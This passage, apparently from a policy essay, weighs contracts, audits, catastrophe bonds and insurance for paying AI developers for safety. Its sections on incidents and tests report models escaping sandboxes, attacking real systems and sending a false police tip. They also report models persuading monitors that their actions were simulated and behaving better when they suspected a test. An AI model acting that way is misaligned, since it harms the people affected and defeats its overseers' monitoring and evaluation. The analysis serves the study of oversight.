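| First search of 141,006 test runs | 3 | $7 million |
| Records found while preparing for METR | 4 | $6 million |
| Wider scan of 481 million records | 4 | $6 million |

The developer would have lost $4 million if it had searched carefully and honestly reported what it found. Unlike workers who hide injuries to earn a bonus, a developer could earn the full amount here without hiding anything, by not searching.

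The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate incident in its own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The first three incidents in Anthropic's own tests involved 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%), though the conditions were very different because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. A contract based on the rate of incidents would have to specify which runs count, or the developer could lower its rate by adding thousands of harmless runs.

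It would also have to specify what counts as an incident. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to get data that required a fee. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The harm was slight because the police system marked the tip as spam. Officials still objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

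Even the developer's view of an incident can change. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the models' behaviour wasn't mainly at fault. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. Under a contract that counted only alignment failures, the total would have risen from zero to three in six weeks without any new incident.

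Checking procedures wouldn't have caught the problem either. Before July, Anthropic could have honestly confirmed on a checklist that these tests ran without internet access, because neither it nor the company that built the tests knew about the open connection. Anthropic had also audited its models' behaviour before release, and says the audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### Behaviour in ordinary use

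Small violations are common enough to count. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found through monitoring that the model got around a restriction in less than 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, 100 million responses could include up to 10,000 violations, enough for a payer to detect a modest change in the rate from one model to the next.

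The number of violations counted depends heavily on the monitor, which is usually another AI model that reads records of what the tested model did. Suppose a model commits 10,000 violations and the monitor catches 80% of them. If the developer switches to a monitor that catches 40%, the count falls from 8,000 to 4,000 and the model appears to have improved. An outside verifier could detect this by secretly adding known violations to the records and checking how many the monitor finds.

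A model can also mislead its monitor. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents it had studied closely. They missed the attack by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning persuaded them that everything was simulated. This problem may be getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's testing that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A falling count of violations could therefore mean that models are behaving better or that monitors are missing more.

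Ordinary use also lacks a comparison as good as the one with human drivers. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the developer may never learn whether the person followed it or got hurt. It would be even harder to learn whether the person would have found equally bad advice through a search engine.

### Better scores from models that recognise tests

Tests avoid some of these problems because the tester can give every model the same task and repeat it many times. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside its task. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, a 92% reduction from Mythos 5's 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking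 behavior* (2026).

But the newer model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. That figure doesn't show how often this affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic, which examined the model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of the records from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

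The next table shows how much this could matter in the extreme case where a model never breaks the rules when it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. All violations then come from the remaining scenarios.

| Share of scenarios where suspicion makes the model behave | Violation rate in the other scenarios, if the overall score is 3.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
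| 96% | 78% |

The score of 3.1% fits both a large improvement and no improvement. If the share was 43%, Mythos 5.2 is far better than Mythos 5. If it was 92%, Mythos 5.2 breaks the rules as often when it doesn't suspect a test as Mythos 5 did in testing. The 43% and 96% figures come from other tests, and Mythos 5 may have held back too, so the last row is not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves.

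Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model may be more willing to attack if it thinks nothing is real, but less willing if it thinks someone is judging its character. Cheema complains that Anthropic has barely estimated the size or even the direction of the overall effect for Mythos 5.2.

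XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test that it had kept separate. But the models may have known they were being tested there too.

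A good score can't rule out a dangerous tendency if the model may have recognised the test, but a bad result is harder to dismiss. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to be in a simulation.

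This makes a test score a poor basis for payment. The developer would earn as much for a model that is better at spotting tests as for one that behaves better everywhere. It might produce a test-spotting model by accident, by training on exercises that resemble the test. It would also lose money by making the test more realistic if the model then misbehaved more often. Volkswagen deliberately did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators could catch Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, but the nearest equivalent for an AI model is its behaviour in ordinary use, which the developer controls and the monitors only partly see.

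### How little a clean record proves

For the worst harms, such as an AI system helping to cause a mass-casualty attack, a payer might simply pay for each year without a disaster. Such a payment would reward luck far more than safety. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% level, set this equal to 0.05. For small p, the answer is approximately:

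p = 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly risk of disaster is below 1% takes about 300 developer-years without a disaster. A developer-year is one developer operating for one year, so several developers can build up the record together. The 300 is 3 divided by 1%, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Developer-years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk still consistent with the record | Time needed with five developers |
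| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 years |
| 100 | 3% | 20 years |
| 300 | 1% | 60 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 years |

Showing that a developer's yearly risk of disaster is below 1% would take about 300 developer-years of data if no disaster occurred, and about 470 if one did. Showing that a safeguard works would take even more data. If it cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison would need more than 4,500 developer-years with the safeguard, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

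The same arithmetic applies to cars. The United States has a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so even if nobody had died, Waymo's 271 million miles would barely be enough to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Injury crashes are several hundred times as common, so Waymo can draw much firmer conclusions about them.

These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same, but developers replace their best models every few months. If five developers each use a model for six months before replacing it, that generation of models provides a record of only 2.5 developer-years. Even a perfect record over that time can't rule out a yearly risk of 70%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the evidence for a lower risk must come from something other than the record. Earlier models' records help only if the new models are similar, but the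 new models are more capable. Developers also copy one another's methods, so five of them may share a flaw and provide less evidence than five independent companies would.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve the problem. A billion conversations without a disaster would show that the risk is below about 3 in a billion per conversation. But if people have 100 billion conversations with AI models in a year, that limit still allows about 300 disasters.

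A payer could instead count warning signs, such as attempts to break out of a sandbox, which happen often enough to measure. But nobody knows how closely these signs are related to disasters, so they could turn out to be as poor a guide as BP's injury figures were.

### Low risk because of limited ability

When there is too little to count, experts can still judge the risk from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, takes this approach, dividing its case on dangerous misbehaviour by its models into eight claims. Two of these are that a severe and widespread hidden flaw is "very unlikely" and that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from one. Overall, the report concludes that the risk of catastrophe was low.

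METR reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

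METR had come to a similar view of another Anthropic report in May. That report said there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, whose evidence it found inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

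If a payer had rewarded Anthropic for low risk in the summer of 2026, it would have paid mostly for the limits of current technology. Anthropic hadn't produced those limits through safety work, and was working to remove them. The payment would probably have fallen as the models became more capable, even if the safety work was improving. But a payer might well want to reward a developer that deliberately held back a more capable model, because the developer's own decision would be reducing the risk.

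These judgements are also hard to tie to payments because they are expressed in terms like "low" or "very unlikely". Two careful experts could disagree by a factor of ten about what such terms mean, and with a lot of money at stake, the developer would have a strong reason to look for the more lenient one.

### What auditors would need to see

Giving auditors better access could at least make the underlying information more reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

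The 2026 incidents suggest that an auditor's access should include the complete records of tests and internal use, because the fourth incident was in a set that Anthropic's own search had missed. The auditor also needs to run the models under altered conditions. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 attack from various points with stronger clues that the internet was real, and found that the model usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Reading the original record would not have revealed this. Employees must also be free to talk to the auditor. Anthropic's agreement with METR for its investigation of the incidents lets staff share confidential information and covers records from outside the incident period. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it.

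An auditor may have much less to work with, as in METR's October review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR got much more access for its study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. An outcome payer would then have to trust METR, or sign a confidentiality agreement and examine the redacted evidence.

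Whether the auditor can be trusted is a separate problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges the ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Its published criticisms suggest that it isn't simply lenient. But Anthropic chose METR and set the terms of its access, whereas the factories in the Gujarat experiment neither chose nor paid the auditors who reported honestly.

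Even an independent auditor with full access would lack an agreed way to measure the largest risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science doesn't yet support the auditing people are discussing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers also don't make standard, precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her objection applies much less to simpler questions. An auditor could already check whether a developer searched all of its records, how many break-ins it found, and how soon it told the victims.

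## Would bonds and insurance against AI disasters reward safety?

Investors and insurers can put a price on a harm even when nobody can count it or agree on how to measure its risk. A catastrophe bond or an insurance policy does this before any disaster happens, so a developer could save money by making a disaster less likely. Car insurance works partly this way, because a driver who crashes usually pays more the next year. But investors and insurers have no record of AI disasters to go on, so their prices would mostly depend on a developer's size, its test scores and someone's opinion of its safety procedures.

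### AI risk bonds

An AI risk bond is a proposed catastrophe bond that a developer would sell to cover harm from its own systems. A third party would hold the investors' money in escrow and pay it to the victims if a system caused a harm defined in the contract. The developer would write that definition itself, because the idea's proposers think no regulator could list every way an AI system might misbehave. Most of their examples are fairly ordinary failures, such as a system that keeps giving false information where accuracy matters.

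The proposers expect investors to demand a higher yield from riskier developers, and they support this with a simple model. A system's effect on the world is a random number, positive for benefits and negative for harm. Investors have an expected value for it, μ, and a spread, s, which is larger when they are less certain. The trigger, τ, is a negative number, and investors lose everything if the effect is as bad as τ or worse. With the bell-shaped curve that the model uses, the chance of this is:

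p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Let r be what investors get back per dollar from a safe investment, and R what the bond pays per dollar if nothing goes wrong. Investors who don't mind risk will buy the bond if:

(1 − p) × R = r

The model's investors are risk-averse, so they want a higher R than this, and they refuse to buy at any yield if the trigger is too easy to reach. The proposers prove that R falls as μ rises, so a developer pays less if investors expect its system to do more good. They also prove that R falls as s falls, provided that μ is above τ, so a developer pays less if investors are more certain about what its system will do.

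The table uses the simpler formula, with a safe return of 4% and effects in billions of dollars.

| | μ | s | τ | Chance of losing everything | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | −10 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Better expected effect | 5 | 3 | −10 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Less uncertainty | 2 | 2 | −10 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| More extreme trigger | 2 | 3 | −16 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

In the last row, the developer has done nothing for safety except rewrite the bond to cover fewer disasters, yet it saves as much as the developer that reduced uncertainty. Under the proposers' own model, investors would accept a lower yield for a narrow trigger because they would be less likely to lose their money. The proposers nevertheless say that investors would demand a higher yield if the trigger were too narrow. Investors might well do so for a vague trigger, but nobody could compare developers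 by their yields until someone else set a common trigger.

The expected effect, μ, is also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. A developer could raise μ by making its system more useful while leaving its worst failures just as likely. The system would still count as safer in the model, because a higher μ shifts the whole curve.

The benefit of less uncertainty depends on what investors learn. The proposers hope that developers will disclose more to reduce s, but disclosure can also reveal bad news. When Anthropic searched its test records in 2026, it found break-ins that nobody had noticed. A developer with a risk bond might have paid a higher yield after publishing findings like these.

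Most investors couldn't judge this themselves, so they would rely on auditors. The proposers accept that auditors can't predict how an AI system will fail, so an auditor would instead certify that the developer follows the best current practices for managing risk. Yet they also ask auditors to rate μ and s, which are predictions. In practice the yield would probably follow the certificate, and the developer would earn a discount for its procedures. The proposers would at least rotate auditors from an approved pool, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient one.

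### A coupon tied to a safety index

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose a similar bond for larger disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages a power grid. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, and Weil is a law professor. Their bond pays investors a yearly coupon equal to the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss. Investors in existing catastrophe bonds have typically received a multiple of 2 to 5, and more for unfamiliar risks. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6:

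- lowest coupon: 2% + 4 × 2% = 10%
- highest coupon: 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory.

At the 10% coupon, a developer pays $10 million a year for $100 million of cover. If it halved its risk and investors recognised this, the coupon would fall to 5% (1% + 4 × 1%), saving the developer $5 million a year. The expected payout would fall by only $1 million a year, so the multiple makes the reward five times the reduction in covered harm. But a developer that convinced investors it had halved its risk, without doing so, would save the same $5 million.

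The 2% is an assumption, and confirming a risk that low would take many decades without a disaster. Reti and Weil would therefore adjust each developer's coupon using a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices and controls. They compare the index to a credit rating and suggest building it from the work of testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

Nobody could check this index the way a credit rating agency can check its ratings, against thousands of companies that did or didn't repay their debts. The index might end up more like the sustainability ratings used in linked loans, which can improve without any fall in emissions.

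The bond needs such an index because it could otherwise create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. If a developer would owe $100 million after a disaster, and the yearly chance of one is 2%, its expected loss is $2 million a year. Halving the risk saves it $1 million a year. Once investors have taken on the loss for a fixed coupon, halving the risk saves the developer nothing until it has to sell a new bond, typically three to five years later.

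The bond would do little to strengthen or weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If a disaster cost $10 billion, $100 million of cover would pay only 1% of the bill.

Reti and Weil hope the market would also reveal information. They argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of AI shares and the bond at the same time. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely cause stock market crashes. A fall in AI shares would affect almost anyone with a pension. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on large American shares since ChatGPT's launch. Reti and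 Weil suggest that bond buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but buyers would lose money on that bet whenever the shares rose.

Trout and colleagues also doubt that bond prices could replace audits and safety standards. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so someone would still have to assess the risk before the bond was sold. Catastrophe bonds are expensive too, because investors must put up all the money in advance. They supply only about 0.5% of cover against cyberattacks.

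### Deciding when the bond pays

Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger and expect early bonds to experiment with them.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court decision | A court orders the developer to pay damages | Accurate about who is responsible | Victims may wait years |
| Measured event | An AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast payment | The event may do little harm |
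| Industry losses | Total losses from AI exceed a set sum | No dispute over which developer is to blame | A careful developer shares the cost of a careless rival |

No catastrophe followed the break-ins of 2026, but a bond that paid out whenever a model entered a real company's systems could still have cost investors all their money. If the payout had instead depended on a court awarding large damages, the bond would probably have paid nothing. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two conditions, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling then releases it.

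Payouts have one advantage over the previous section's bonus for having few incidents. A developer facing claims from victims would want to report a disaster, because the bond would help pay those claims. It would still have a reason to keep quiet about near misses, because reporting them could raise its next coupon.

Readers of Reti and Weil's essay thought it said too little about what would trigger a payout. One asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, if several companies' models worked together, or if AI helped someone get a biological weapon that a human then released. A contract could cover some of these cases, but each added clause would create more grounds for legal disputes.

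Another reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurement or industry, so a payout would be worthless. Reti and Weil answer that the bond would reduce the risk beforehand, because precautions against the disasters it covers would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for some precautions, such as stopping criminals from stealing a model. It is less convincing for a model that hides its aims until it is very capable, because a developer could prevent many smaller disasters without learning how to detect such a model.

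### Companies that can't pay for the harm

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and each year runs a 1% risk of causing $200 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $600 million a year would halve that risk.

| | For the public | For the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly value of halving the risk | $1 billion | $250 million |
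| Worth $600 million a year? | Yes | No |

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer with more money at stake might demand the safeguard or charge more without it. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that even the largest companies can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Trout, who also led the 2026 report, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents.

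Trout found that large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion themselves, but that paying that much might bankrupt several AI startups. Those figures date from mid-2025, and the leading startups have grown much larger since. But no company could pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, and guesses that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much the same if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. They are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and they may be overconfident about the risks. This is a guess about a few people, but it is a reasonable warning against expecting too much from any financial penalty. An insurance premium might still help by making developers pay this year for the risk of a distant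 disaster.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making an AI developer's rivals pay any damages it can't. In the example above, the responsible developer would pay $50 billion and the other developers would divide the remaining $150 billion. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. A rival with a 40% share would owe $60 billion.

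Developers would then have good reason to watch one another, share safety tools and pressure reckless competitors. They know much more about the technology than regulators do. But they may not want to let competitors into their laboratories, and a careful company could owe billions for a disaster it could not have prevented. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that developers could agree on safety practices.

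The formula itself would mostly reward developers for being small. If a developer doubled its safety staff but kept the same computing power, models and revenue, its share of the bill for a rival's disaster wouldn't change. It would gain only by making a disaster of its own less likely.

To limit moral hazard, Friedman prefers a rule that makes the responsible company pay until it has nothing left. But bankruptcy could push its staff and technology towards less scrupulous owners, so he also considers letting rivals pay before that point, as a loan. Neither rule would matter much if courts rarely held AI developers liable.

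American nuclear power plants already share liability in a similar way. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the plants' owners together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues credit this system with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market. The system would be harder to copy for AI, because reactors change slowly and inspectors can use what they learn at one plant to check the next.

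### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance also creates moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for it. The studies that Trout reviews suggest this happens in some industries and not in others. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Its effect on frequent, minor pollution was weak at best, and some studies found that it made matters worse. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. They were already safer than average, but the improvement came after monitoring started.

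Liability insurers can also save money without preventing any harm, because they pay for what a court can prove. Some cyber insurers have sent in lawyers after a break-in to keep damaging findings out of court, which stops other companies from learning from the mistake. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it wasn't careless. Hiding evidence of carelessness would then save an insurer less money, so it would have more reason to prevent accidents.

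The most useful precedent may be American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to what the inspectors find. Meltdowns, like AI disasters, are too rare for their number to guide prices, so premiums depend on a plant's condition and procedures instead of its results. But the insurer has much more to lose from overlooking a serious danger than an auditor who checks a client's compliance for a flat fee, because it may have to pay for the resulting accident.

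Trout would require the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Developers couldn't use a captive, an insurer they own, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. They would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A 25% discount would save a safer developer $30 million to $50 million a year, several times the saving in the bond example.

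Since ordinary insurers wouldn't sell that much, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses in other industries, partly because members don't want to pay for one another's accidents. But a mutual of five AI developers could agree on lax standards that suited all of them. Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial-strength rating, which should discourage it from charging too little.

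The legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers will struggle to tell a safer AI developer from a riskier one, as they have with cybersecurity. Trout agrees that this will be hard, but points out that insurers can refuse to cover a company that hasn't taken particular precautions. Many cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use more than a password to log in. Insurers can also charge more to a company that operates on a larger scale or in a more dangerous field.

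Requiring precautions and basing premiums on size could both reduce harm, but neither pays for safety results. Required precautions make a developer follow a checklist, which may be a good one. A premium based on size rewards a developer for selling less AI, which might be worthwhile if companies are releasing products too quickly, but it gives the developer no reason to make the same amount of AI safer.

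### What insurers cover in 2026

Few insurers price AI risk separately. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. If a business pays the same premium whether or not it uses a dangerous AI agent, its insurance gives it no reason to choose a safer one.

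Insurers have started to limit silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses because it doesn't exclude them. Since January 2026, they have been able to use a standard American form to exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers have also written their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the forms filed. An exclusion leaves businesses with less protection, but it also makes them pay for their own mistakes. A company that can afford to pay may therefore have more reason to be careful than it would under a badly priced policy.

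Other insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures such as false answers and leaked data. The largest policies pay up to $50 million. According to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, some insurers examine a customer's AI systems and management before offering cover, and others are trying policies that pay a fixed sum after a specified failure.

AI catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Insurers can normally pay large claims because most customers don't make one in the same year. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI systems, so one faulty model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this risk of simultaneous claims the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario with about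 $100 billion in direct damage, 200 times the maximum payout from Reti and Weil's proposed first bonds.

Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, think policies worth billions are possible by 2030. They want insurers to use test results when setting prices, which they compare to measuring how quickly a car stops rather than asking whether it has brakes. They compare four sets of AI standards and find that only one, AIUC-1, requires a system to reach set scores. Trout's employer publishes that standard, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest. Critics have also pointed out that the company would profit from a larger market for AI insurance.

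Basing prices on test scores would tie them more closely to safety results, at least for common failures. An insurer could compare the scores with its customers' later claims for false answers or leaked data, and drop any test that didn't predict those claims. For catastrophes, it would have no claims to compare, and a model might behave well only because it recognised the test.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose filling part of this gap with an exercise modelled on one in American terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury invents a detailed attack and requires most insurers in that market to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so a similar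 exercise for AI disasters would probably be cheap.

Estimating what an attack would cost if it happened would help insurers decide how much money to hold, and might reveal weaknesses that governments could fix. But the insurers don't estimate how likely an attack is. A price that rewarded safety would need both figures, and most of what a developer can do for safety changes the likelihood.

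## What contract could pay an AI developer for safety?

A contract could reasonably pay an AI developer for making its models harder to misuse, or for fixing dangerous flaws in other people's software. Paying it for each year without a catastrophe would achieve very little. The failures of earlier contracts suggest six tests for any such deal:

1. The result happens often enough for the payer to tell good work from luck.
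2. The baseline is fair. Utah's preschool contract mostly paid for results that would have happened anyway.
3. The developer neither chooses nor pays the verifier. Factories in Gujarat did both, and their auditors under-reported pollution.
4. Hiding harm costs the developer more than reporting it.
5. The sum is large enough to change a decision, which the discount on a sustainability-linked loan rarely is.
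6. The payer will hold to the terms when results are bad. English councils often agreed to pay more for each outcome instead.

The penalty needed to deter a developer from hiding harm depends on the chance of getting caught. If a developer loses $1 million for each incident it reports, and outsiders would discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $5 million.

The table applies the tests to four possible contracts.

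| Test | Fewer injuries from driverless cars | Software flaws fixed, or properties proved | Resistance to misuse in secret tests | Years without a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fair baseline | Yes, but it makes luck matter more | Difficult for fixes, easier for proofs | Yes, using an older model | No |
| Independent verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer allows secret testing | Hardly needed |
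| Hiding costs more | Usually | Little to hide | Only with a heavy penalty | Yes |
| Large enough sum | Probably | Yes, for a dedicated team | Only in a very large contract | No |
| Firm payer | Probably | Probably | Only with another supplier ready | Probably |

### Crashes and catastrophes

Driverless cars come closest to passing every test, because outsiders can count their injury crashes. But human drivers would be too easy a baseline for Waymo, whose cars already have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The payer would mostly pay for progress that Waymo made without a contract.

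Waymo's record from the year before would be a fairer baseline, but small improvements are hard to tell from luck. Cutting its rate from 0.7 to 0.6 injury crashes per million miles would mean about 10 fewer crashes over 100 million miles, a change that chance alone could easily produce. Waymo also has strong reasons of its own to prevent injuries, because regulators can take its cars off the road.

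A bonus for avoiding catastrophes has a much worse problem, which is that it barely rewards a developer for reducing the risk. Suppose a payer offers a developer $50 million for each year without a catastrophe, and the yearly risk is 1%. The developer has a 99% chance of collecting the bonus each year. Halving the risk raises that chance to 99.5%, which adds only $250,000 a year to its expected income. To raise that gain to $100 million, the payer would have to offer $20 billion a year, and it would almost certainly owe the full amount whether or not the developer halved the risk.

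### Software flaws and proofs

Anthropic's search for security flaws shows how much a payment would depend on which step the payer counts. Since April 2026, its Project Glasswing has given selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to each project's maintainers. The table uses totals that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November, except in the last row, which comes from its public ledger of individual flaws. The price of $1,000 is hypothetical.

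| What the payer counts | Number | Payment at $1,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 | $38.0 million |
| Flaws that outside security firms confirmed | 6,009 | $6.0 million |
| Flaws that maintainers heard about | 5,087 | $5.1 million |
| Flaws with a released fix | 629 | $629,000 |
| Flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | $217,000 |

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger listed 4,866 other flaws that maintainers had heard about but not fixed. By that count, about 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed. Using Anthropic's own figure of 629 fixes, the share is about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Glasswing* that the larger number includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. A payer could defend either definition,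 but would owe nearly three times as much under Anthropic's.

Paying for fixes is still much better than paying for discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's count of possible flaws rose by nearly 12,000 in two months, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has persistently criticized the project, but maintainers do seem to be overloaded. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity.

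Paying for discoveries would give a developer a reason to send maintainers even more reports of doubtful flaws. Paying for fixes would encourage it to check its reports first and help write the repairs. But its payment would then depend partly on maintainers, who decide what to fix and when. Anthropic describes human capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck.

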